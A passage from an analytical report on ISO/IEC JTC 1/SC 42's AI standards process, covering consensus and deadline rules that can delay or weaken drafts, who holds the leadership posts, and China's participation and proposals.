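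SC 42 can change a standard's scope by resolution. In October 2024 it approved what it called a clarification for its standard on AI system logging, according to a copy of the resolutions from the Bureau of Indian Standards. Under the new wording, the document "describes common capabilities" and provides requirements and guidance on an information model to support logging. One could read this as limiting the requirements to the information model, so rewording one sentence may change what a standard requires. The resolution does not indicate that anyone wanted a weaker standard.

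**Softer wording.** A country that wants "should" instead of "shall" submits a comment with the replacement text, which the working group can accept quickly. Less obviously, the group could move a requirement to an annex that only gives information, or let each developer choose its own pass mark. Such a change can be good drafting. If laboratories can't yet agree on how to measure a capability, a requirement to stay below a fixed score would not be verifiable, and the drafting rules would count against it. The comment alone may therefore not show whether an objector wants a weak standard or an accurate one.

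If a committee can't resolve the technical issues in time, ISO/IEC suggest publishing a technical specification while work towards an International Standard continues. The technical management board can also order the secretariat to submit the latest draft for publication in this form. But the full standard may never follow. The committee must review the first edition of the specification within five years, and can then confirm it for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes.

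**Appeals.** A single P-member can appeal against an SC 42 decision within eight weeks. The appeal goes to JTC 1, then to the technical management board, and then to the council board, whose decision is final. The grounds are a breach of the rules, or harm to trade or to public interests such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a decision on a proposal or draft must also raise a question of principle or concern a draft that threatens the reputation of ISO or IEC.

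The fixed periods for a full set of appeals total 44 weeks, and JTC 1 and the technical management board also need time to consider the case. However, work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal can delay only publication. A country that favors safety requirements could also appeal, on safety grounds, if it thought the committee had stripped them from a text.

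Outsiders will rarely find out who used these tactics. Participants are not allowed to comment publicly on the positions that others took at a meeting, and the meeting cannot be recorded if even one person objects. Even when successive drafts become public, they may not show who asked for the changes.

### How delay can become defeat

Projects already under way must also reach the enquiry stage within 30 months and the approval stage within 36, with one possible extension for an International Standard. According to 濱岡 (2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains the Directives, in the presentation *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, ISO and IEC cancel projects that have passed 36 months, including technical reports, from 5 October 2026, but any project with an existing extension automatically gets the full 12 months.

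Rossi presents the limit as a way to strengthen discipline. But in ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a personal post its author calls somewhat cynical, a long-time member of JTC 1's information-security subcommittee argues that it gives countries more scope to delay standards they consider contrary to their national interest. A country could, for example, draw a project into side issues until it misses its deadline. The post gives no case of a country doing this, but the arithmetic supports the worry.

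Suppose SC 42 approves the testing standard and the working group takes a year to write the first committee draft. The draft goes out for 8 weeks of comments, and the secretariat spends 4 weeks compiling them. It proposes to move on, and two P-members object at the end of the 8 weeks they have. The working group calls a meeting with 6 weeks' notice. The meeting fails to agree, and the next draft appears 12 weeks later. The round has taken 38 weeks. If the same thing happens again, the project looks like this:

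| Event | Weeks after approval |
|---|---|
| First committee draft | 52 |
| Second committee draft | 90 |
| Third committee draft | 128 |
| Deadline for the enquiry stage | 130 |

The third draft needs at least 8 weeks for comments, but only 2 remain before the enquiry deadline. Without an extension, the project would end even though no country had voted against the standard. With the full extension, the deadline would presumably move to week 182. One more slow round would put the fourth draft at week 166 and its comments would be ready at week 178. Another challenge from two P-members could then push the draft past the deadline.

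Two countries couldn't do all this alone, since the chair would have to accept twice that the meeting had failed to agree. The leaders could also have moved faster by scheduling a meeting for three weeks after each set of comments was ready and then redrafting in six weeks. Each round would then have taken 21 weeks. The third draft would have gone out in week 94 and its comments would have been ready by week 106, with 24 weeks to spare. The chair could also have put a revised draft to a two-thirds vote. The tactic works best against a slow secretariat or a chair who doesn't like overruling people.

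A draft that only just reaches the enquiry stage in time may still miss the deadline for the approval stage, about 26 weeks later. The enquiry vote takes 12 of those weeks, which leaves 14 to answer comments and prepare the final text. The Directives allow up to 16 weeks for that work.

Supporters of a cancelled project can submit the old text with a new proposal, but they have to win the first ballot again and find experts willing to start over. Many of them would probably accept a technical specification or a few changes from "shall" to "should" rather than risk that at week 128, so an objector may get more from the approaching deadline than from the cancellation itself.

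### Protection against capture, or pressure towards the weakest text?

On the favourable view, consensus protects the committee from capture. A company or government that sends many experts can't simply push through a text that suits its own products, because others can insist on a hearing and force the drafters to answer them. This protects small countries, as well as everyone who would be affected by a bad test that has majority support.

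On the unfavourable view, consensus moves a text towards what the most reluctant important member will accept. If the members can't agree on a requirement, the easiest way to finish is to drop it. People who want a standard lose more from delay than those who don't, so they make most of the concessions.

Both views predict near-unanimous final votes, so comparing drafts is a more useful way to choose between them. A committee may vote yes because it has solved the problems or because nothing is left in the text to object to. If consensus mainly protects against capture, objections should remove favours to particular companies and correct technical errors, and countries asking for stricter rules should succeed about as often as countries asking for looser ones. If it mainly weakens texts, requests for looser rules should succeed more often. Scopes should also shrink from draft to draft, requirements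 should become recommendations, and planned standards should end up as specifications or reports.

The answer may vary with the subject. Members have little reason to weaken a definition of machine learning, but they have more reason to weaken a rule that could stop a company from releasing a model, because some would clearly lose from it. The answer also depends heavily on what supporters of a strict standard can do if the talks fail. If the European Union would otherwise write a stricter standard, countries that dislike strict rules have a reason to accept a moderately demanding international text, and the deadline puts pressure on them too. If supporters have no alternative to SC 42, they will have to give way as month 30 approaches.

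## What power do the chair, convenors and editors have, and who holds these posts?

On a contested safety standard, the working group's convenor would probably have the most influence, followed by the project editor, who writes the text. The chair matters most at a few turning points, such as the decision that a draft is ready for the enquiry vote. American, Irish and British nominees hold most of the posts that a frontier safety text would depend on. China leads one of the 11 working groups and has supplied at most about a tenth of the committee's project editors.

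### The secretariat and the chair

The secretariat is the national body that runs a committee's administration. JTC 1 chooses SC 42's secretariat, unless two or more countries want the job, in which case the technical management board chooses. ANSI has been SC 42's secretariat from the start. It keeps the post until it gives 12 months' notice, or until a majority in JTC 1 decides it has persistently failed in its duties. Because the post has no fixed term, China can't wait for ANSI's to end and then bid for it.

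ANSI appoints the committee manager, Heather Benko, who prepares agendas, launches ballots and posts the committee's decisions within 48 hours of a meeting. Much of this work is clerical, but ISO/IEC also expect ANSI, as the secretariat, to propose cancelling a project that runs far behind schedule or lacks support, or turning it into a different type of document. If a standard on dangerous capabilities were about to miss its deadline, ISO/IEC would expect ANSI to suggest what to do with it, and the members would decide.

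The secretariat also nominates the chair, and two-thirds of the JTC 1 P-members voting must approve the nominee. The first term can last up to six years and can be extended by up to three more. The chair judges consensus and can also shorten the ballot on a new proposal, skip the committee draft and choose the next step after an enquiry vote.

Chairs must act in "a purely international capacity", can't be delegates to their own committee and have no vote. If the members split equally, the chair can't break the tie and the members have to keep discussing the question. The lack of a vote is a more dependable limit than the duty to act internationally, because nobody can check whether a chair has put a national view aside.

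Some of the chair's influence is informal. Wael William Diab, the chair, sat with Benko on the small committee that worded the resolutions at the October 2024 plenary, along with people from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Philippines, France and Japan. SC 42's 2025 business plan also says that SC 42's leaders developed ideas with outside organisations, and that the OECD proposed a project as a result. A chair who wanted SC 42 to take up frontier safety could encourage a proposal in the same way.

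However, holding these posts doesn't win votes for the United States. The chair and the committee manager were both American in October 2024, but American objections to new proposals that month didn't stop any of the ballots.

### Convenors

The committee appoints each convenor for up to three years, and a convenor can serve any number of terms. Before a term ends, the committee manager issues a call for candidates that stays open for at least six weeks. The convenor's national body has to confirm the appointment, but only the committee can replace a convenor. When a post is vacant and more than one person wants it, the members hold a six-week ballot and the candidate with the most votes wins, even if that is much less than the two-thirds a chair needs.

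Convenors must also set aside national positions, but they have more day-to-day control over a text than the chair does. They arrange their group's meetings, judge whether the group agrees, and can invite a guest expert to up to two meetings. They also report inactive experts. If an inactive expert's national body gives no satisfactory answer, ISO or IEC removes the expert from the group, and the national body can't reappoint them for a year.

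According to Filip, the trustworthiness group held 41 teleconferences between the April and October plenaries of 2024, including six on human oversight and five on reliability. Few experts can have attended them all, so the timetable affects who gets to argue about which text. The group had planned to recommend ballots on five proposals at the October plenary, but recommended only two. It held back the other three, including one on watermarking and one on the governance of human oversight, because they needed more work. Filip doesn't record who made that judgement. The plenary did not vote on launching any of the three.

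In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 kept one limit on the power of convenors who run meetings to settle comments. If an issue needs a response from national bodies and the meeting hasn't considered it, the convenor must give those bodies at least four weeks to reply.

### Project leaders and editors

SC 42 normally names the same person as leader and editor of a new project. The members endorse the nominee when they agree to launch the ballot. They then reappoint editors in batches, as they did at the October plenaries of 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. An editor can stay with a subject for years. Wei Wei of Germany, for example, was editing SC 42's terminology standard in 2020 and an amendment to it in 2024.

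The committee can also replace an editor. In October 2024 Nicholas Poirier of Canada replaced Takashi Egawa of Japan as editor of a preliminary item on human oversight.

Editors follow the group's instructions and can't accept or reject comments on their own authority. Earlier editions of the Directives also required project leaders to set aside national positions. But a group often agrees on an idea and leaves the exact wording to the editor, and a tired group may not notice that a "shall" (a requirement) has become a "should" (a recommendation).

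An editor has the most freedom when few other people contribute. In 2024 the trustworthiness group cancelled two meetings on a standard for the robustness of neural networks because it had too few contributions to discuss. On a project like that, much of the editor's first draft may survive because nobody offers an alternative. A frontier safety standard would attract far more attention, which would leave the editor less freedom and give the convenor more disputes to settle.

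### Who holds the posts

ISO's page for SC 42 listed ANSI as secretariat and Diab as chair in June 2026. The other names below come from the September 2025 business plan, so some may have changed since. The end dates of the convenors' terms come from the October 2024 resolutions.

| Post | Holder | Country (national body) | Term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | ANSI | United States | No fixed end |
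| Committee manager | Heather Benko | United States (ANSI) | No fixed end |
| Chair | Wael William Diab | United States (ANSI) | End of 2027 |
| Foundational standards (WG 1) | Marta Janczarski | Ireland (NSAI) | End of 2027 |
| Data (WG 2) | David Boyd | United States (ANSI) | Not listed |
| Trustworthiness (WG 3) | David Filip | Ireland (NSAI) | End of 2027 |
| Use cases and applications (WG 4) | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | Japan (JISC) | End of 2027 |
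| Computational approaches (WG 5) | Ning Sun | China (SAC) | Not listed |
| AI testing (JWG 2) | Adam Leon Smith and Stuart Reid | United Kingdom (BSI) | End of 2027 for Smith |
| Health informatics (JWG 3) | Shusaku Tsumoto | Japan (JISC) | Not listed |
| Functional safety (JWG 4) | Riccardo Mariani | Italy (UNI) | Not listed |
| Natural language processing (JWG 5) | Lauriane Aufrant and Avashlin Moodley | France (AFNOR) and South Africa (SABS) | Not listed |
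| Conformity assessment (JWG 6) | Martina Paul and Graeme Drake | Switzerland (SNV) and Australia (SA) | Not listed |
| Financial services (JWG 7) | Aditya Mohan and Jim Northey | Ireland (NSAI) and United States (ANSI) | Not listed |

Ireland has three of these 15 convenor posts, more than any other country. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have two each, and China has one.

China has led the computational approaches group since it began as a study group in 2018. Ning Sun was the group's secretary before becoming convenor in 2022. Its current projects include performance measurement, efficient model training and lightweight models, which have little to do with severe harm. But its long-term roadmap includes artificial general intelligence, and if SC 42 took up that subject in this group, a Chinese convenor might lead the work.

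### Editors by country

The next table counts editing posts separately for the editors SC 42 reappointed in October 2020, those it reappointed in October 2024, and the new nominations at its two plenaries in 2024. A person who edits two documents counts twice, and each co-editor counts once. The table uses the country the committee lists beside each name, and this may differ from the editor's nationality.

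| Country | Reappointed, October 2020 | Reappointed, October 2024 | New nominations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Germany | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Others | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **11** | **27** | **20** |

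The columns overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Two of India's five new nominations also concern subjects that moved from a preliminary item in April to a formal proposal in October. Some nominees may never have started, because their proposals still had to pass a ballot.

The October 2024 list omits several active projects, including functional safety and the Chinese-led group's work on lightweight models, so it may understate China's share. The committee added 17 projects in the year covered by the 2025 business plan, but the plan names no editors. The count is therefore a rough picture of 2024.

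China's share was 9 per cent in the first column, 7 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. The two Chinese editors whom SC 42 reappointed in October 2024 were responsible for documents it had already published. China also had two new nominees that year. Wanzhong Ma was to edit a standard for describing machine-learning models, and Lingzhong Meng was to co-edit one on performance measurement with an American, Michael Thieme. The members agreed unanimously to put the performance measurement project to a ballot.

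China's market regulator says China leads the development of 29 foundational international AI standards and 49 for particular sectors, according to People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The three sets of SC 42 records show Chinese editors on only five documents. The official count presumably includes other bodies' standards or later projects, or uses a looser definition of leadership than holding the editor's post.

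### The dispute over Diab and Huawei

*Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018), published in June 2018, two months after SC 42's first meeting, identified Diab as a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. It reported that countries had fought hard over the secretariat before ANSI won it, and called the choice of Diab as chair, and of Beijing for the first meeting, "a consolation of sorts to China".

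Huawei, Diab's reported employer, was also part of the Chinese delegation at the Beijing meeting he chaired, and had contributed to the white paper on AI standards that the delegation presented there. A chair's salary and career may depend on an employer, whichever country nominated them. The rule against chairs being delegates doesn't address this because it covers only national roles.

The counterargument is that Diab was an American nominee. JTC 1 listed him as "Mr. Wael William Diab (US)" when it appointed him chair in 2017, and later officer lists from SC 42 and JTC 1 give ANSI as his national body. China could still have been pleased with the appointment. Companies often take part in other countries' standards work. For example, the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM and Intel helped with the same white paper.

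SC 42 lists each officer's national body but not their employer, so its lists don't show where Diab worked after 2018. His term was due to end in 2024, according to an older copy of ISO's page, but now runs to the end of 2027. Extensions normally come from the secretariat, so ANSI presumably supported this one, years after the Huawei link became public.

The plenary records contain no sign that Diab favoured China. A Chinese-edited proposal went to a ballot over British and American objections in October 2024, but so did an Indian-edited one that drew more objections, and the members, rather than Diab, approved both. Better evidence of bias would be a pattern in the chair's own decisions, such as finding consensus more readily on Chinese drafts than on others, but nobody has documented one. The 2018 report is still a good reason to ask Diab to declare his interests, but it is weak evidence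 about his conduct.

In June 2026 ISO clarified its procedure for declaring interests. It told chairs, committee managers and convenors to put neutrality and the international interest above any other. They should be ready to declare their interests and, if necessary, document them. Committees should also invite everyone to declare interests at the start of each meeting, but experts needn't make a separate declaration if their only interest is already known. The guidance doesn't mention project editors, who write the text, and it relies on people to report their own conflicts.

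### The succession in 2027

ISO/IEC limit a person to nine years as chair of the same committee. JTC 1 appointed Diab in October 2017, so by the end of 2027 he will have served about ten years, or more than nine and a half counting from May 2018, when ISO and IEC finished ratifying the committee. ISO may have counted his term from January 2019 or allowed an exception, as its chief executive and technical management board can do. Under the ordinary rules, Diab can't have another extension.

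Twelve months before a chair's term ends, the head office asks the secretariat for a candidate, so ANSI should get that request at the end of December 2026. ANSI can name a candidate or, if it has none, open a 12-week call for nominations. The nominee needs approval from two-thirds of the JTC 1 P-members voting, and can spend up to a year as chair-elect before taking over.

JTC 1 may choose the successor in May 2027. *JTC 1 Plenary, 4 – 8 May 2026* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026) announces chairs-elect for two other subcommittees, each to serve a three-year term starting in 2027. Every subcommittee must also submit a succession plan each November, under a decision announced after the May 2025 plenary (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025), so ANSI may already have written down its thinking about the next chair.

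China could try to have ANSI's nominee rejected, which would take more than a third of the votes in JTC 1. It can't put forward a candidate of its own unless ANSI asks for nominations. ISO and IEC encourage secretariats to consider people from other countries, but leave the choice to the secretariats.

Another American chair would add to an already strong American position. ANSI also runs JTC 1's secretariat, and ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026) appoint ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, as JTC 1's chair for 2027–2029. A chair from a third country might be easier for both the United States and China to accept.

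SC 42 could also appoint a vice-chair, a post that does not appear in its 2025 list of officers. The chair and committee manager would have to propose the person, and two-thirds of the members voting would have to agree. A vice-chair must have real duties but can't take over the chair's responsibilities and has no right to succeed the chair.

The convenor elections may matter more for safety standards. The terms of SC 42's convenors for trustworthiness and AI testing both end in 2027. If either post becomes vacant, China could nominate an expert, who would only need more votes than any other candidate to win. Filip and Smith may also stand again, since convenors have no term limit.

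### Where an officer could change a safety text

A country that wanted to influence a frontier safety standard would find the editor's post the easiest to get. It could propose the standard itself and nominate the editor on the proposal form. The other members could object to the nominee or vote the proposal down, but if they wanted the standard, they might accept the nominee too.

China has already had an editor, Xiaoqi Cao, on the SC 42 document that comes closest to addressing loss of control. That document is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. SC 42's later guidance on human oversight, with Egawa as editor, extends that specification, so the wording Cao's group agreed on could affect the newer text. This gives the first editor lasting influence, but it isn't evidence that Cao weakened anything.

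There is no documented case of an SC 42 officer changing a safety text to suit a country or an employer. The closest case involves the planned standard on AI systems that nudge people's behaviour. When the project moved to SC 42 from the European committee that had started it, the transfer included wrong information about the editor. An acting editor therefore ran the first international meetings, where the experts agreed on major changes to the draft. SC 42 later confirmed Enrico Panai as editor.

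In October 2024 Filip presented a new scope for the standard, labelled as an editorial change. It kept the requirements for designing responsible nudging but dropped the processes for self-assessment or third-party audits "to build a trustworthy ecosystem". The stated reason was neutrality about conformity assessment, the principle that a standard shouldn't decide who checks whether a product complies. This is an ordinary ISO and IEC drafting rule, and it would also apply to a frontier safety standard.

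Removing audit processes is still a substantive change, but the October plenary's resolutions contain no decision on the new scope. Filip gives a reason for each change but does not record whether the convenor, an editor or a national expert first asked for it.

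## How does China take part, and what does it propose?

China leads about a tenth of SC 42's projects and supplies about an eighth of its registered experts. Government bodies organise this work and reward people for doing more of it. Two of the 11 projects that China has led so far concern safety. One is the guidance on generative AI risks. Its narrow internal ballot in 2024 was the closest SC 42 has come to a vote on frontier safety.

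### The institutions behind the Chinese vote

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the State Administration for Market Regulation, holds China's vote. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also has a large influence on technology standards.

Much of the public detail about the Chinese side comes from SESEC, a project that follows standards work in China with funding from the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards organisations. According to SESEC's *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), MIIT administers SAC/TC28, the national committee that mirrors JTC 1, and guides it jointly with SAC. SAC/TC28 includes SAC/TC28/SC42, the mirror committee for SC 42.

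The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute, does the daily work. It provides the mirror committee's secretariat, which also manages Chinese experts' registration in SC 42. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) reports that CESI also hosts the secretariat of SAC/TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, which has written its own AI safety framework. CESI therefore sees most of what China writes about AI safety, at home and abroad.

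In July 2025 the mirror committee had 62 expert members, 602 enterprise members and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). It had 14 working groups in December 2023. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek are among the companies that work on its texts. Foreign companies sometimes take part too. NVIDIA worked on a Chinese standard for benchmarking AI servers, and Siemens was the only foreign company involved in the first two parts of China's national standard on large language models.

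A separate body, the National AI Standardization General Group, coordinates national AI standards and decides who is responsible for each. By December 2025, it and the mirror committee had identified 344 national and sector standards for China's AI programme. China was then leading five unfinished projects in SC 42, so international work is a small part of what the two bodies do.

### How a national text becomes a proposal

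Many Chinese standards start in an industry association, where companies and CESI write a first version. The mirror committee may then rework it as a national document, which can be guidance (GB/Z), a voluntary standard (GB/T) or a mandatory standard (GB). SESEC has noticed that GB/Z documents, which companies used to ignore, increasingly serve as prototypes for GB/T and GB standards.

The mirror committee's working group for fundamental and international standards does the preparatory research on subjects the committee wants to take to SC 42. SAC can then submit a new work item proposal (NP) in China's name. Alternatively, Chinese experts can first persuade one of SC 42's own working groups to recommend the idea. The data group recommended the Chinese-edited proposal on describing machine-learning models before the October 2024 plenary considered it. Either way, the proposal needs the usual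 two-thirds majority and experts from five countries.

The steps don't always come in this order, and Chinese proposals also go to bodies other than SC 42. CESI's method for benchmarking AI servers began as an association standard in 2021. It became the basis for an IEEE standard in 2022, and China published a national standard on the subject in 2025.

China also adopts SC 42 standards as national ones. In December 2023 SAC wanted, in principle, to convert every suitable SC 42 standard. By July 2025 the mirror committee had adopted two important ones, on AI terminology and AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001).

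SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) describes a meeting at which Alibaba Cloud staff proposed a Chinese national standard on generative AI risks. The same staff contribute to SC 42's guidance on the subject, now ISO/IEC TS 25568, and their proposal borrowed its framework. But one of them said the SC 42 document's technical content was unlikely to be directly applicable in China, and they planned changes too large for the national standard to count as an adoption of the SC 42 document. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national version first.

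This is relevant to the fear that China will distort international safety texts to suit its own rules. If China can write whatever it needs into a national standard, it has less reason to fight over wording in SC 42. On the other hand, a finished Chinese standard would give its drafters a text to bring back to the committee, where an existing draft is hard to compete with.

### What the state asks for

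The best account of the official incentives is Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by a subsidiary of an American defence contractor. Exovera found the forms on which Chinese standards staff report their international work to SAC. The forms ask for:

- the number of chairs, vice-chairs, secretaries and registered experts in ISO and IEC
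- the number of international standards they led, and the number they took part in
- the number of votes they were due to cast, and the number they did cast
- the number of meetings they attended and of people they sent
- the number of international standards they turned into Chinese ones

These figures don't measure the quality of standards or whether a country obstructs them. They count yes and no votes the same, and nobody gets credit when a foreign proposal fails. An official can therefore improve the figures by proposing standards, filling posts and attending meetings, which is mostly what China does in SC 42.

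Some government funding in China rewards work on international standards. In March 2022 the Chaoyang district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, to any organisation that helped to write one. This was the district's highest rate for any type of standard, but it would pay for only a few trips to plenaries. The state also awards prizes, with special consideration for people who have held posts in ISO or IEC. Exovera could not establish how much the central government spends on this work, because the published budgets combine it with other foreign expenditure.

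The official plans also set numerical targets. MIIT's 2024 guidelines call for China to take part in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. "Taking part" is a loose requirement that a country with experts in nearly every SC 42 working group could easily meet.

The mirror committee's own plans are more ambitious. In July 2025 it aimed to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones and take leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also planned to promote its AI benchmarks abroad, including ways of evaluating artificial general intelligence. In June 2026 an MIIT official told attendees at its meeting on AI agents to promote Chinese standards globally. SC 42 had no separate project on agents that summer, so China may well propose one.

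The clearest evidence that the Chinese government follows individual ballots comes from the mirror committee's plenary in December 2023. Participants heard that SAC was concerned about each vote in SC 42 and its impact on China, according to SESEC's *Report on the Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023). SAC and MIIT also wanted more Chinese proposals. SESEC doesn't report any instruction on how to vote.

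Other governments also have plans for international standards, but the Chinese state runs the work more closely. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, quotes an Australian ministry that wants international standards to reflect Australia's values. In a July 2024 plan, the US government promised incentives for taking part in standards work.

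### How many experts China sends

SC 42 publishes total attendance at its plenaries but not the size of each delegation. Standards Australia (2025) expected more than 180 experts at the October 2025 meeting, and Indiplomacy (2026) reported more than 250 from over 35 countries at the April 2026 meeting in Singapore. Neither figure is broken down by country.

The closest available figure comes from the plenary of the parent committee, JTC 1, in Chengdu in November 2025. China sent 29 experts, out of more than 100 delegates in total, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. That is less than 29 per cent, but the meeting was in China and covered all of information technology, so the figure is not a reliable guide to China's share of the seats at SC 42.

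The number of registered experts is a better measure because the figures are for SC 42 itself. China had 85 in December 2023 and 106 in July 2025. The committee reported more than 800 in total in September 2025, so China's share was about 13 per cent. An equal split among SC 42's 49 P-members would have given each about 16. The committee doesn't publish figures by country, so outsiders can't tell whether the United States, Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom has more than China.

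In December 2023 the mirror committee's secretariat announced that it would remove 42 of the 85 Chinese experts for inactivity, and SESEC reported that very few of those registered were still active. Part of the reason may be that the reporting forms count registered experts whether or not they do anything.

The removals may not have gone ahead in full. If 42 people had left and the 23 recruits of 2024 had joined, the total would have been 66. To reach 106 by July 2025, the secretariat must have kept or readmitted many of the inactive experts, or recruited another 40 people within months. Inactive experts are a common problem. In May 2024 India's mirror committee also decided to remove registered experts who did not contribute, according to minutes from the Bureau of Indian Standards.

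Other figures cover ISO or IEC as a whole. China Daily reports that about 5,000 Chinese experts take part in ISO's work. The United States Studies Centre counted 21 Chinese secretariats and convenorships in ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023. The 2023 total put China third, behind Germany and the United States and ahead of Japan and the United Kingdom. In IEC, China had 15 secretariats in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. China's rise in SC 42 is less striking, partly because the committee is young and China has taken part since its first meeting.

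### How many projects it leads

In December 2023, China's mirror committee counted six SC 42 standards, finished or in progress, led by China, which it put at 12 per cent of SC 42's projects. Two years later it counted 11, six of them published. That is about 11 per cent of SC 42's total in September 2025 (40 publications and 61 active projects). The number of projects China leads has nearly doubled, but SC 42's total has grown about as fast.

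The 11 projects are also far fewer than the 78 AI standards that China's market regulator says it leads. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that China drove 69 international standards to publication in JTC 1 in five years. About six of those came from SC 42, so China has been much more active elsewhere in JTC 1.

According to SESEC, Chinese experts also led two SC 42 working groups by December 2025, one on data and one on computational approaches. SC 42's business plan from three months earlier names an American as head of the data group. Either a Chinese expert took over that autumn or SESEC made a mistake.

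The resolutions from the October 2024 plenary of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 identify editors and objectors by country, so China can be compared directly with the other large participants.

| October 2024 plenary | China | United States | Japan | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proposals sent to ballot, by editor's country | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing posts renewed | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
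| Objections to resolutions | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

India supplied the editors for three of the six new proposals and South Korea for one. On this evidence, India was the most active source of new work; Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom did more of the editing, and the United Kingdom and the United States raised most of the objections. One meeting is a small sample, but it doesn't fit the claim that China floods the committee with drafts.

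### What the projects are about

SESEC lists the 11 projects by title. The table sorts them by subject.

| Subject | Published | In development in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and model description | ISO/IEC 5259-4, data quality process framework | ISO/IEC 25623, model description framework |
| Measuring performance | ISO/IEC TS 4213, classification performance | ISO/IEC 4213, performance on a wider range of tasks |
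| Knowledge engineering | ISO/IEC 5392, reference architecture | ISO/IEC 25872-1, adding knowledge to pretrained models |
| Computing and efficiency | ISO/IEC TR 24372, computational approaches; ISO/IEC TR 17903, computing devices | ISO/IEC TS 42112, efficient model training |
| Safety and risk | ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability of automated AI systems | ISO/IEC TS 25568, risks in generative AI systems |

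Only two of the 11 are mainly about safety, and both are technical specifications rather than International Standards. Performance measurement could help with safety testing, but these two documents deal with tasks such as classifying and recommending things. None of the titles mentions dangerous capabilities.

China leads the TS 25568 project, so it was almost certainly not among the six members that voted no in the 2024 internal ballot. In this case China, a rival state, was asking for a document about AI risk, and other countries were trying to stop it or had doubts about it.

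People may mean different things by "risk", though. In October 2025 China published a national standard, GB/T 46347, for grading how well organisations manage AI risk. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) lists the standard's core sources of risk as algorithmic discrimination, data bias, privacy infringement, misuse of deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like. These are real harms, but the list omits loss of control and help with biological weapons. A sincere Chinese proposal on AI safety could therefore leave out the risks that most worry frontier safety researchers.

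China is not alone in bringing such subjects to SC 42. The current project closest to frontier testing, ISO/IEC 42119-8 on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, came from Singapore. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

### What happened to the proposals

It isn't possible to calculate a success rate for Chinese proposals because SC 42's plenary summaries mention the ballots that members agreed to hold and the projects they approved, but don't list the failures.

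The Chinese proposals known to have met resistance at or just before a ballot still passed. India's mirror committee decided in May 2024 to vote against the proposal on efficient model training, which is now an approved project. The model description framework is also an approved project, despite the British and American objections.

Two older Chinese proposals, on interfaces for big data systems, did worse. At SC 42's second plenary, in California in October 2018, the members sent them to the new data working group for further discussion, along with an Indian proposal on managing the process of data analysis. India's proposal went to a ballot after the April 2019 plenary, became a project that October and was published as ISO/IEC 24668 in 2022. The Chinese proposals aren't among the ballots or new projects in the plenary summaries that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 published for the next four years,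 or on SESEC's list of projects that China has led.

The proposals probably lapsed in the working group without a vote. The experts may have found them weak or too narrow, or used parts of them in another document. No published record contains a reason or the name of an opponent. Sending a proposal away for discussion was also not unusual, since the same meeting sent a Canadian one to a study group led by a Chinese convenor.

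The episode makes the more recent successes weaker evidence of support for Chinese proposals, because only proposals that get through expert discussion reach a ballot. China's opponents also didn't need a third of the votes to stop a Chinese project, since they could stall it in discussion. Opponents of a frontier safety proposal could do the same.

### What the numbers buy

A country with many experts can take part in several SC 42 meetings at the same time. For the October 2024 meeting week, the foundational standards group alone had at least 11 working sessions scheduled between the opening and closing plenaries. Most of the drafting takes place afterwards, in online meetings between plenaries. A country with two experts has to choose which texts to follow, while China can assign someone to nearly all of them. In 2023, its registered experts covered 90 per cent of the working groups.

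People who are present can suggest wording, volunteer as editors and notice when a sentence changes, which could be decisive in a group where few others contribute. China's strength on dull subjects, such as computing devices, may be partly due to fewer people wanting to write about them.

China still has only one vote. A new project needs five countries to name experts, and China counts as only one of them even if it names a hundred. If 20 Chinese engineers raise the same objection in a working group, the convenor can treat it as one objection, because consensus depends on the interests concerned rather than the number of people who object.

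Leadership posts also give a country only limited influence. A Chinese expert chairs JTC 1's subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces, but at the Chengdu plenary Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom questioned the scope of its work, and JTC 1 asked the subcommittee to report back on clarifying that scope.

National totals also don't show the role of companies. The United States Studies Centre points out that a multinational can pay for experts in the delegation of each country where it has an office. Some analysts think Chinese companies such as Huawei began by hiring experienced Westerners to represent them in standards bodies. These people may not appear in the Chinese figures.

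### A coordinated campaign, or a late entrant catching up?

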